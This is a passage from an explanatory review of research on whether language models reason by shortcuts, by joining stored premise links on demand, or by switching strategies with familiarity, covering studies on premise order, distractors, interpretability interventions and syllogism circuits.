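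With these changes in place, the researchers increased the number of layers from 8 to 128. On proofs of up to six steps, the longest in training, the deepest networks did about as well answering directly as writing out the proof. On longer proofs, writing out the steps still worked better. As the networks got deeper, a probe could also identify more reliably which intermediate conclusions followed from the premises. Vompa and Tammet interpret this as a sign that the networks work forward from the facts, though they did not test whether the answers depended on what the probe detected.

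In the arithmetic study, doubling the layers from 12 to 24 did not improve accuracy. The tasks differ, but a plausible explanation for the contrast is that extra layers help little until training favors step-by-step computation. If so, reliance on shortcuts comes partly from what models are trained on and is not a fixed limit of transformers.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large language models. The networks in the logic study were tiny, the problems were synthetic, and each token came with a label for its logical role. The networks could also attend in both directions within a problem, whereas most language models can attend only to earlier tokens. The conclusion to be tested was part of the problem, so the networks could apparently use it when encoding the premises. The study therefore does not show that they would have combined the premises without a conclusion to test.

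### Earlier evidence from altered prompts

Before researchers looked for particular shortcuts inside models, they found that small changes to a prompt could turn right answers into wrong ones. Much of this evidence comes from models that are now several generations old.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave four models sets of if-then rules and asked for a written proof. The conclusion always followed from the rules, and they varied only the order of the rules. On problems that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo produced a valid proof 96.5 per cent of the time when the rules came in the order of the proof, and 76 to 84.5 per cent in other orders. PaLM 2-L fell from 88 per cent to 57.5 per cent when the rules came in reverse order. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 30 per cent to 2 per cent or less.

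An effect of premise order might mean that models do not build a ranking of the five people, since a finished ranking would be the same in any order. It might also mean that they build one less reliably from some orders, particularly as each token can only attend to earlier ones. The errors are more informative, and the most common one was inventing a fact. Chen and colleagues found that this happened because the models tended to use the rules in the order listed. If the next rule needed a condition that the model had not yet established, the model asserted the condition anyway. Using the next rule listed is a shortcut in the full sense, because it gives a valid proof only when the rules happen to be in the right order.

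The same researchers reordered the sentences of 220 school maths problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 85.0 per cent. This drop probably overstates the usual effect of order, because they tried different orders until a model failed, then used that order if it didn't change the problem's correct answer.

Later models seem to depend less on premise order, at least on short problems. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models three-step problems in different orders, the order mattered much less than subtracted variables did. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still lists sensitivity to order among the basic weaknesses of language models, but the studies it cites on this point are from 2023 to 2025.

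Another shortcut is to choose the next premise in a written chain of reasoning because it shares a name with the question. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a problem that asks how many apples Judy has. The answer depends on Walter's number, which depends on Peggy's. Another premise says how many apples Judy's mother has, which is irrelevant but includes Judy's name. When the researchers added distractors of this kind to school maths problems, PaLM 2 used them in 57.9 per cent of its solutions, compared with 18.4 per cent for distractors without a shared name. For GPT-4, the figures were 35.5 and 21.1 per cent.

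The researchers also found that models were more likely to choose a distractor in the early steps of a solution, when the answer was still several steps away. They conclude that the models could plan only a few steps ahead and chose by superficial resemblance when the answer was further away. By contrast, the networks that Ye and colleagues specially trained usually identified all the necessary quantities before writing anything. The shortcut also did limited harm, because a model can unnecessarily calculate the mother's apples and still get Judy's right. The study measured whether solutions contained unnecessary steps, which the models had been told to avoid.

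Aoki and colleagues tested only four models, all from the GPT-4 generation or earlier. On their artificial problems, GPT-4 almost never used a distractor in the first experiment, while Llama 2 used one in 67.7 per cent of solutions when the names overlapped. This suggests that stronger models rely less on shared names, but the study did not test current models, many of which are trained specifically to reason at length before answering.

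### Alice's brother

The best-known example of this kind is the problem of how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues published the problem in 2024 and have since extended it into a family of tests, described in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026). They changed only the numbers, kept them at seven or below, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

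GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. GPT-4o averaged 59 per cent over four versions of the question, Claude 3 Opus 51 per cent and GPT-4 48 per cent, while most other models averaged below 40 per cent. The models did much better when asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, so they could count Alice among the girls and add one. A single representation of the family would be enough to answer both questions, so the models either had not built one or did not use it to answer the question about the brother.

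It is less clear what the models did instead. The obvious shortcut, repeating the number of sisters in the prompt, would fail for every pair of numbers. The large differences between pairs suggest that the numbers themselves affected which method a model used, or how well it carried it out. Unlike the arithmetic study, this one identifies no rule that predicts which versions a model will get wrong.

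Publishing the problem also made it less useful as a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the problem appeared, scored close to 100 per cent on it. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy collapsed on a similar unpublished version that mentioned both. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data included the original problem. They reproduced the pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Llama went from getting almost no answers right to getting nearly all of them right on most versions, but it still did poorly on the version with both names.

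Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, did better but were still unreliable. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 per cent and o1-mini 53 per cent. Across this version and two harder ones, most reasoning models with about 32 billion weights averaged between 30 and 60 per cent, while the largest conventional models, including the one DeepSeek-R1 was built on, stayed below 20 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still varied strongly with the numbers in the problem. One smaller model trained on reasoning text from the DeepSeek-R1 family scored 94 per cent on a benchmark of competition maths problems but 0.3 per cent on the friends problem.

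The closed models o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 per cent over the same three versions. The paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong fluctuations, but its later comparison describes o3-mini as fluctuating only weakly. Nezhurina and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the closed models had seen similar problems in training. The paper appeared in January 2026, but these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores may not represent current systems.

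### Building a test that excludes shortcuts

A test can show that a model combines information only if it rules out easier ways of reaching the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, did this for facts that models learn in training. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer by recalling the year, 1984, and then the host. But it might also answer "the United States" because many of its training texts mention that country and Johansson together, or because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

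The researchers removed every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They used this collection because developers rarely publish their training data, and they confirmed their main result using Google Search. They also removed questions that a model could answer from part of the wording, such as which country the University of Washington is in. When they tested a model, they counted only questions for which it could give both facts separately. They excluded questions it could answer without being told the starting point, and answers in which it wrote down the intermediate step. By these standards, 85 per cent of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

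The resulting dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions, and the researchers used it to test 41 models. The best models combined the two facts more than 80 per cent of the time when the intermediate step was a country, but only 5 or 6 per cent of the time when it was a year. Larger models were only slightly better. When the models could write out their reasoning, they did much better and the type of intermediate step mattered less.

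The result for countries is good evidence that models can sometimes combine facts internally without a shortcut. However, the filtering removed most of the candidate questions, leaving only 166 with a country as the intermediate step, compared with 6,975 with a year. Yang and colleagues also found that the models' internal states represented the intermediate answer more often for the types of question they answered well, which fits the idea that the models were going through that step.

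Unlike these facts, which are in the weights, the height premises are in the prompt and concern invented people, so a tester doesn't need to search billions of documents. The tester can still apply the rest of the method by checking that the model answers correctly about each premise on its own, and by removing a necessary premise to see whether the model gives the "right" answer anyway.

The tester can also pair the original premises with a second set in which Ana is taller than Dee, Dee than Cal, Cal than Ben, and Ben than Eve. Every name appears as the taller and as the shorter person as often as before, but Dee is now taller than Ben. A rule that only counts these appearances must give the same answer for both sets, so it will be wrong about one of them. Vompa and Tammet used the same idea in their training data.

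### People make similar mistakes

Critics often treat a model's failure on a reworded problem as proof that it was never reasoning. The psychologists Studdiford and Lupyan questioned this in *Wrong for the Right Reason?* (2025) by comparing models with people. They found that models sometimes answered correctly for the wrong reason, but also that many of the models' worst mistakes resembled human ones. Their larger study, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), compared 142 people with 46 models on 433 short problems about everyday events.

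Each problem describes a scene and offers two ways to complete it. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, since the soup is not on the stove. In another, a painting is north of Ali, who turns around. The painting is still to the north, but this problem was harder for both people and models than the same problem about a distant city.

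People were right 71 per cent of the time on average, and Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched theirs, was right 61 per cent of the time. Across problem types, the model's preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. The human errors were not just lapses of attention, since people in a second group of 70 who answered a problem twice tended to repeat their mistakes (a correlation of 0.60), and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

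Small changes in wording had large effects on people's answers. When the coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent said correctly that the coffee would get colder. Fewer than 1 per cent gave the same answer when the coffee was replaced with stew. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that if sensitivity to irrelevant details shows that a system is not reasoning, then people do not reason either, a conclusion they consider dubious.

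They also examined the models' attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to the relation, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads in Gemma-4-12b quickly made its answers less like people's. Switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The results were similar when the researchers combined 15 models. They conclude that the models contain abstract representations but behave like people mainly by matching patterns in the content.

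The comparison with people undermines the inference that a model that fails to generalise is not reasoning, but it does not undermine the shortcut view itself. Studdiford and Lupyan think that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday situations, so they extend the shortcut view to people instead of defending models against it. The finding that people often manage without a unified representation of the premises gives little support to the view that models build one.

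The internal evidence is also less decisive than it may appear. Human accuracy on these problems varied with their content, so heads that respond to content should matter for reproducing that variation. The effect on how strongly the models favoured the correct answer is more direct evidence about reasoning. This effect was in the same direction, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

Some of the human "errors" may also be reasonable readings of an incomplete story. People who hear that stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. The researchers acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, so they asked only which completion was more likely. The height premises leave much less room for such assumptions, because they fully determine the answer and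 readers know nothing else about the invented people. Someone who gets the stew problem wrong might still order the five people easily, so a model's failure on the height problem needs to be compared with people's performance on that same problem.

The answers of the most capable models also matched people's less closely, because these models avoided common human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 87 per cent, both well above the human average. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the models' internal states and draw no firm conclusion about how they work. They suspect that the models still match patterns but have learned to form abstractions better suited to the task. The scores are equally compatible with a more accurate internal model of each scene.

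## The view that models store separate links and join them when asked

On this view, a language model stores the four height premises as separate links and joins them only when asked. A model that does this can answer correctly without a shortcut, even though it inferred nothing beyond the premises before the question arrived. The best evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, who altered models' internal states in ways that should affect the answers differently depending on whether the models had joined the links in advance.

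They studied 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. Every prompt contained instructions, two premises about three people or things, and a question, in that order. In the main example, everyone is female, Alice has a daughter Beth, and Beth has a daughter Carol. The models had to answer in one word, without writing out any reasoning.

The 14 settings cover kinship, orderings (such as height, age and which building is further east), signed interactions (such as one gene activating or repressing another) and equivalence (such as whether two variables are equal). Models with more than about ten billion weights inferred the unstated relations in most settings. They did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced the ordinary names.

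Good scores are weak evidence when there are only two premises, because a shortcut such as "Alice is always taller" gives the right answer for the only pair left to infer. The case for stored links therefore depends on the interventions.

### Recombining internal states

The vectors at the premises form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. The model computes its key-value memory from this grid, so changing the grid changes what the model can retrieve when it processes the question.

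Qin and colleagues call their method a mosaic experiment. They run the model on two or more prompts and record the grid for each. They then build a new grid from parts of the recorded ones, for example by replacing one row of a "control" grid with the corresponding row of a "donor" grid. They choose the mixture so that competing hypotheses about what the rows contain predict different answers. They then ask the model a question and measure the probability of each possible answer. During this step, they hold the premise vectors at their new values so that the model can't recompute them from the text. For every model and setting, they repeat each experiment 50 times with new names.

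A mosaic experiment, unlike a probe, runs the model on the altered grid, so a predictable change in its answers shows that it can use the information. But no real text produces a mixed grid, so an odd answer may mean only that the model received conflicting rows. The results are also hard to interpret when the model can't do the task in the first place.

The method builds on *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). They told LLaMA and Pythia models, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. When they replaced the vectors at "France" with those from a prompt that had a different country in the same position, the model paired Alice with the new country. The vectors at a country's name must therefore also carry a label that ties the country to a person.

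Feng and Steinhardt averaged over many prompts to estimate how the labels of the first and second pair differ. Switching the labels of the two countries cut the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Switching the labels of the people as well brought it back to at least 97 per cent, since each person then matched the right country again. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect. But nobody in these prompts appeared in two facts, so the experiments could not show how a model connects premises.

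### One role for each person

Qin and colleagues first tested what a model stores when it reads that Alice has a daughter named Beth. The model might attach the tag "has mother Alice" to Beth, or it might keep a description of the family without names and attach each name to a role in it.

The control prompt was about Alice, her daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol. The donor prompt described the same family structure with Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The researchers replaced the control row at the first "Beth" with the donor row at the first "Eve". If that row carries a tag, the model should still name Daisy as Eve's mother, but if it only attaches a name to a role, the model should now name Alice.

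The models answered that Eve's mother was Alice and, more surprisingly, that Eve's daughter was Carol, even though Beth was still Carol's mother in the second premise. Carol remained Alice's granddaughter. Eve had replaced Beth in both premises, although the researchers had changed only one of the two mentions of Beth.

After the swap, a model that stored only the order of the words would hold "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which contains no information about Eve's daughter. A model that stored two separate mother–daughter pairs could not identify her either, because only a repeated name would join the pairs, and no name repeats. Qin and colleagues conclude that the model has one role for each of the three people, which they call a symbol, and that the middle role is the same in both premises. When they asked who Alice's daughter was, Gemma-3-27B divided its probability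 between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names were attached to one role. The pattern was similar in every setting, for every model that could do the task.

The first "Beth" comes before the second premise, so its row can't include the fact that she has a daughter. The connection has to form at the second "Beth", where the model must match the name to the first mention and reuse its role. Eve received the same role in the donor prompt, so the model links Carol to her.

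The researchers also checked whether the roles were just positions in the text. In one test, they swapped the rows of Alice and Beth after the model had read the premises, so that each received the other's positional signal. In another, they added spaces before the premises so they could record each name at the other's usual position. Neither change had much effect on Gemma-3-27B's answers.

Order of mention is harder to rule out. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts, for example that Alice eats the apple and Bob eats the pear. He measured how the model's state at the end of the prompt changed when the question moved from one fact to another, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average change to the model's state for a new list of four facts made it answer from a different fact, as expected, in 84 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5-7B,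 54 per cent for Gemma-3-4B and 36 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes almost never worked. The models located the fact by its place in the list, not by the name in the question.

In Zhou's swap experiment, Beth and Eve were both the second person mentioned, so the role that Eve took over might be "second person" rather than anything specific to families. This would fit Qin and colleagues' claim, because they treat a role as a bare label and the relations between roles as separate information. A label like "second person" can connect two premises as well as any other if Beth has the same label in both. Zhou's lists gave each person only one fact, so they do not show how models handle someone who appears twice.

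### Adding a name to a role

If any name can fill any role, the model needs a way to put them together. Qin and colleagues propose that it simply adds two vectors. The row a(n, s) for a name n in the role s would then be

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_sym(s),

where φ_name(n) depends only on the name and φ_sym(s) only on the role. Subtracting the rows for one name in two different roles cancels the name and leaves a role-swap vector:

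δ = a(n, s₂) − a(n, s₁) ≈ φ_sym(s₂) − φ_sym(s₁).

This vector should be the same for everyone. The researchers computed it from two prompts, one with Daisy as the grandmother and one with her as the granddaughter. They added the vector to Alice's row in the control grid and subtracted it from Carol's. If the equation holds, Alice's row becomes φ_name(Alice) plus the granddaughter's role, and Carol's becomes φ_name(Carol) plus the grandmother's role.

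The models then answered as if Alice and Carol had changed places. Daisy's name did not appear in the control prompt, so the vector must have carried a role independent of her name. Feng and Steinhardt found that labels add in this way for unconnected facts, and the new result extends this to people in a connected structure. Addition would also explain why the models handled random strings as names, since a model that adds labels doesn't need to have seen a particular name in a particular role before.

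The experiment worked in most settings but not in some of the orders, notably those whose premises placed buildings east of, north of or ahead of one another. Qin and colleagues suspect that the tokens after each name hold copies of its role that the intervention left unchanged. The test is uninformative for the two equivalence settings, because swapping the first and last items changes none of the relations.

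### Joined before or after the question

The results so far show that a model keeps track of who is who across both premises. It might also have worked out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, or it might hold only the two mother–daughter links. To distinguish these possibilities, Qin and colleagues changed only the first relation. Alice has a daughter Beth in the control prompt and a mother Beth in the donor prompt. In both prompts, the second premise is that Beth has a daughter Carol.

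If Alice's generation is numbered 0, Beth is at −1 and Carol at −2 in the control prompt, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In the donor prompt, Beth is at +1 and Carol at 0, so Carol is Alice's sister. The researchers replaced the control rows for the second "has daughter" and for "Carol" with the donor rows. If the model composes in advance, the donor rows place Carol at 0, and the model should answer that she is Alice's sister. If the model composes on demand, the donor rows contain only the link from Beth to Carol, which is the same in both prompts. The model should then join that link to the control link from Alice to Beth and answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter.

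The answers generally followed the control prompt across settings and models, which supports composition on demand. The result is more convincing because the instructions encouraged models to work out the family in advance if they could easily do so. They told the models that they could use facts that follow from the premises, and the family prompts also told them to keep track of who is related to whom as they read.

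However, the researchers replaced only the rows up to and including "Carol", so the row for the full stop after her name still came from the control prompt. A model that had stored its conclusion at the full stop would also have answered "granddaughter". The experiment is therefore good evidence that the conclusion is not stored at Carol's name or at the relation before it, but weaker evidence that the model had not drawn the conclusion at all.

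The test is also less informative for heights than for families. In the height version of the donor prompt, Alice is shorter than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol, so nothing follows about Alice and Carol. A model that composed in advance should answer "Unknown", but Qin and colleagues found that models don't reliably give this answer when it is correct. In addition, a model following the rule that Alice is always taller would give the same answer as one that composes on demand. Using exact ages avoids the first problem. If Alice is one year younger than Beth and Beth is one year older than Carol, then Alice and Carol are the same age, so a model that composed in advance would have a definite answer.

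If the result holds, models have a unified representation in that each person has a single entry, but they mostly haven't drawn the conclusions before being asked. This is evidence against the strongest version of the view that models build an integrated model of what they read. It is also evidence against the simplest shortcuts, because a rule about which names tend to come first can't explain why Eve acquires a daughter that no premise gives her. The result also makes it more plausible that the network in Ye and colleagues' study joined the premises only when the probe named two quantities.

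### Where models seem to compose in advance

In some cases, most of them involving families, the answers moved towards the donor prompt and sometimes matched it closely. When Qin and colleagues exchanged the control and donor prompts, so that Beth was Alice's mother in the control, Gemma-3-27B's answers followed the donor on some two-step questions but followed the control on another about the same grid. Llama-3.1-70B also produced an exception with the prompts as they were before the exchange.

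The exchange also disrupted the answer to whether Beth is Carol's mother, although both prompts state that she is. Composition in advance explains this. In the mixed grid, Beth is at +1, from the control, and Carol is at −2, from the donor, so they are three generations apart and Beth's place no longer fits that of Carol's mother. The donor rows might instead have contained a copy of the link between Alice and Beth, which the model then used when it joined the links, but that doesn't explain the disrupted answer about Beth and Carol.

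Plots of the internal states of Llama-3.1-70B suggest that the combined information might be at the second relation word ("daughter" or "mother"), where the states depended on both relations. At the last name, they depended mainly on the second relation. The model may therefore hold both separate links and some composed information, and use one or the other depending on the question.

Qin and colleagues don't know what determines the choice, and suggest that it may reflect some statistical feature of the training data. The prompts may also help explain it, since only the kinship settings included the instruction to keep track while reading. They can't fully explain it, because the model treated different questions about the same grid differently. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found a similar mixture on tasks that apply one function to the result of another. Models sometimes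 computed the intermediate result and sometimes went directly to the answer, and the geometry of their word vectors predicted well which they would do. The choice was only weakly related to accuracy, so a model's scores may not reveal a mixture of methods.

### A false memory that works in one direction

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that stores links has to find Beth's role from her name, follow the link to her mother's role, and find the name attached to that role. Keys determine which entries the model retrieves and values supply the content, so the first step needs names in the keys and roles in the values, while the last step needs the reverse.

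Qin and colleagues tested this by removing names from parts of the model's memory. They averaged the memory over 100 prompts with different names, which keeps the structure but blurs the names, and replaced some of the keys and values with these averages. The models could still answer when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later layers. They failed with the opposite arrangement. The three steps require the first arrangement because the model needs Beth's role before it can retrieve her mother's name.

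Few entries have to contain names. On the family questions, Gemma-3-27B's performance began to fall noticeably only when names remained in about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 per cent of the total. The researchers kept about 5 per cent for heights and 11 per cent for genes. At some stages, the entries they removed could also support the answers, so the ones they kept were sufficient but not necessary.

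They then edited the memory at "Alice", replacing the values that carry her name with the corresponding values for Daisy and leaving the keys unchanged. The model's answers now contradicted each other. It answered Daisy when asked who Beth's mother was, but still answered Beth when asked who Alice's daughter was, because it could still find Alice's role from her name in the keys.

Models handle yes-or-no questions differently. "Is Beth's mother Daisy?" already contains both names, so a model can look up both roles and compare them without retrieving a name. When the researchers replaced the keys for Alice with those for Daisy, the false memory appeared in both directions, and the model answered yes to both this question and "Is Daisy's daughter Beth?"

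The edit shows that the model doesn't use a single record of Alice for every question about her. It doesn't show that the model's description of the family is inconsistent, because the edit left the links between roles unchanged. Two questions about the same mother and daughter can depend on different stored vectors, so an experimenter can corrupt one answer without affecting the other. Some edits had unexpected effects, for example in the speed and compass settings. Qin and colleagues attribute these effects to other copies of the names in entries they had not edited.

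### The shared term in a syllogism

A syllogism also joins two premises through a shared term, such as B in "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights, completes "Therefore all A are". They looked for the model's circuit, the small set of components that produces the completion.

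They measured the model's preference for C over B as

δ = logit(C) − logit(B),

where a logit is the score from which the model computes a token's probability. To find the components that depend on the shared term, they replaced the second B with an unrelated letter, which breaks the connection between the premises. They then restored individual internal states from the intact version and observed how far δ recovered.

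The model is initially biased towards the wrong answer, B, because "All A are" has already appeared once, followed by B, and some attention heads promote repeating it. Other heads detect that B occurs twice. A head about halfway through the network then lowers the score of B, and later heads carry C to the end of the prompt. Kim and colleagues describe this as correcting an error, and note that it differs from how an expert would apply a rule of logic.

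In the family experiments, the model uses the shared person to get from one premise to the other, whereas in GPT-2 the shared term, B, is mainly a wrong answer that the model has to suppress. Suppressing B comes close to a shortcut, because the conclusion of a syllogism never contains the shared term, and a model that rules out B only has to prefer C to pass the test. The model still has to detect that the premises share B, but it doesn't have to represent A as linked to C through B.

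In GPT-2, the suppressing head acts at C in the second premise, before the model reads "Therefore". Some of the circuit's work is therefore done before the prompt indicates what to conclude, but this work establishes only that B repeats, not that all A are C. Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B showed a compatible pattern. In two small Qwen 2.5 models, however, the suppression happened at the last token of the prompt.

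The circuit worked for only some kinds of syllogism. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 15 valid forms, and it was right at least 60 per cent of the time on four of them, none of which contained negative statements. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four. GPT-2 was right less than 50 per cent of the time on eight of the other forms, which is hard to reconcile with a general method for joining premises.

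### How far world knowledge intrudes

The circuit that Kim and colleagues had found with letters remained necessary when words replaced the letters, whether the premises were true ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") or false ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). On its own, the circuit largely restored performance when the premises were true but not when they were false, so other parts of the model must contribute when the premises conflict with common knowledge.

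The researchers also changed the subject of the argument, such as "men", which should make no difference to whether the model prefers "mortal" to "humans". The change had no average effect on δ in arguments that used letters, but it reduced δ by 0.66 on average in those that used words, though the effect varied widely between examples. Among the other models, false premises did not affect accuracy uniformly. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy was 81 per cent with true premises and 70 per cent with false ones, while Pythia-1B's was 31 per cent with true premises and 43 per cent with false ones.

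Later work suggests that larger models have the problem too. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found a significant bias towards believable conclusions in most of the models it tested. The organisers of SemEval, a series of shared tasks for language technology, made this bias the subject of a competition in 2026. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), entrants scored lower if a conclusion's believability influenced their system's judgement of its validity.

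This is compatible with the finding that models did as well with random strings as with names, because a random string only removes associations that might help or mislead. Qin and colleagues did not test premises that contradict what the models had learned in training, for example that a mouse is taller than a horse and a horse is taller than a giraffe. Their results show that the structure doesn't depend on particular names, but not whether conflict with strongly learned facts would disturb it.

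### From three people to five

The family premises always came in order. Beth ended the first premise and began the second, so the model could connect them as soon as it read her name again. The scrambled height premises don't allow this, because the two halves of the order connect only at the end. A model that assigns one role to each person could still store all four links correctly, but Qin and colleagues did not test scrambled premises.

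Longer prompts may also make it harder to find the right entry. In Zhou's experiments, the first fact in a list was the easiest to reach, and the later ones were less distinct from one another. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes how a model can also retrieve an item without using its position, either by the name it was asked about or by a pointer from the item to itself. Zhou notes that in earlier work, models turned to these methods in the middle of long lists, where position becomes unreliable. The system of roles may therefore describe short prompts better than long ones.

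Qin and colleagues call their description approximate and suspect that much of a model's flexibility comes from departures from it. Their method requires access to internal states, so they could test only open models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights. They also note that written reasoning would make it harder to distinguish building a representation from drawing inferences from it.

Joining links on demand also takes more computation as the order grows, because a model that joins links one after another has to make all the joins within the layers available after the question arrives. The experiments by Qin and colleagues use two premises, so no pair is more than two steps apart. They therefore can't show whether distance makes a comparison harder or easier, as *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* could with orders of nine items. They also can't show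 whether a model that follows links between three people would still do so with a longer or more familiar order.

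## The view that models switch method with familiarity

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, a 2026 study by Jacob Russin, Joonhwa Kim and colleagues, proposes that people and language models compare ranks they have already learned when the items are familiar, and work through the stated relations step by step when the premises are new. For example, most people know at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster, even though they have never compared the two, but they have to go back to the premises to tell whether Ben is taller than Dee.

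Russin and colleagues use the term "geometric strategy" for comparing learned ranks, because a network can store ranks as positions along a line. They use "algebraic strategy" for working through the premises, because this method applies one rule, transitivity, to whatever the premises mention.

The algebraic strategy is a form of composition on demand. In the geometric strategy, the model prepares conclusions in advance, during training, so the ranks of windmills and toasters do not represent premises in a prompt. A model could still apply this strategy to new premises by ranking the five people as it read about them. Russin and colleagues expect models not to do this, and test this by measuring how accuracy changes with symbolic distance.

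### Why distance has opposite effects

A reasoner who compares learned ranks makes most mistakes on items that are close together. Suppose that two items are d steps apart and that the reasoner's reading of the gap contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The reasoner answers correctly unless the noise reverses the gap, so

P(correct) = Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x.

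A reasoner who works step by step has to find and join d premises. If each step succeeds with a probability of 0.95 and the reasoner guesses whenever the chain breaks, then

P(correct) = 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.95ᵈ.

The table gives both results as percentages, using σ = 3, the value Russin and colleagues use in their illustrations.

| Steps apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by comparing learned ranks | 63 | 75 | 84 | 91 | 95 | 98 |
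| Chain completed without a break | 95 | 90 | 86 | 81 | 77 | 74 |
| Correct by working step by step | 98 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 89 | 87 |

Russin and colleagues model the step-by-step method slightly differently. Their reasoner makes no mistakes but can run out of steps, and it sets off in a random direction. Starting from Ben, it might go down through Cal and reach Dee in two steps. Or it might go up to Ana in one step, find nobody taller, and conclude that Dee is shorter than Ben. For two items d places apart in an order of n items, the average number of steps is (n − 1 + d)/4, provided they are not neighbours and neither is at an end. With nine items, this is 2.5 steps for items two apart and 3.5 for items six apart, so distant pairs still take longer, but only modestly.

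They also argue that chaining premises step by step takes fewer operations than ranking everyone when the premises are new. To rank all five people, a reasoner has to read four premises and then make one comparison, whereas any two people are on average two premises apart. However, this calculation assumes a single question. For Q questions about the same premises, ranking takes 4 + Q operations and chaining takes about 2Q, so ranking takes fewer from the fifth question onwards. While reading the premises, a model has no information about how many questions will follow, and a transformer has to process every premise anyway. The number of operations is therefore a weak reason to expect that models won't rank people as they read.

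### How people do it

In Russin and colleagues' first experiment, 40 adults judged which of two objects a group of aliens preferred. They spent 100 trials with feedback learning a single order of seven pictures, and every question compared neighbours in that order. On most trials they could also see a row of clues, each showing which of two objects the aliens liked better. They then took one test on the learned pictures with the clues hidden and another on new pictures with the clues visible.

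Accuracy rose with distance on the learned pictures and fell on the new ones. Response times for new pictures grew from about 5 seconds for neighbours to about 15 seconds for the most distant pair, while those for learned pictures stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds. The response-time pattern was also more consistent across individuals. Of the 40 participants, 39 slowed down with distance on new pictures, but only 22 showed both expected trends in accuracy.

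This is good evidence that people can use either method. It is weaker evidence on whether they combine new premises in advance, because the clues stayed on screen beside the question. Participants knew what they had to find out and could look up each link when they needed it. Someone who had to memorize the clues before hearing the question would have more reason to work out the whole order.

### The same test on networks

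Russin and colleagues also trained ten small transformers to solve ordering problems by writing out the steps, then taught each one a fixed order of seven items. As in people, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in the learned order but fell with distance in new orders. The fall in new orders is unsurprising, since the researchers had taught the networks to work step by step, and it depended on which steps they taught. Other networks that learned to write down each new conclusion (Ben is taller than Cal, so Ben is taller than Dee) instead of copying out the premises needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs than for close ones.

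The tests on pretrained language models are more informative, because nobody had trained those models for this experiment. The researchers tested 22 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test familiar facts, they asked about the populations of countries, US states and cities, the areas of countries, and the weights of animals, without giving premises. To test new premises, they assigned random heights to 11 people with common first names, listed the ten neighbouring pairs in scrambled order, and put the question last. They repeated this with invented cities.

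The researchers asked only about the inner seven items and tested each pair in both directions, so a model could not succeed by recognising the ends of the order or by always answering "true".

The main comparison excluded four models because they did no better than chance on the familiar facts. In 15 of the other 18 models, immediate answers became more accurate with distance for familiar facts and less accurate with distance for new premises.

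They then let the models reason in writing and measured how many tokens each needed to reach 90 per cent of its best accuracy. In 18 of the 19 models for which they could make the comparison, new premises took more tokens than familiar facts, and the number needed for new premises grew with distance.

### What the fall in accuracy can prove

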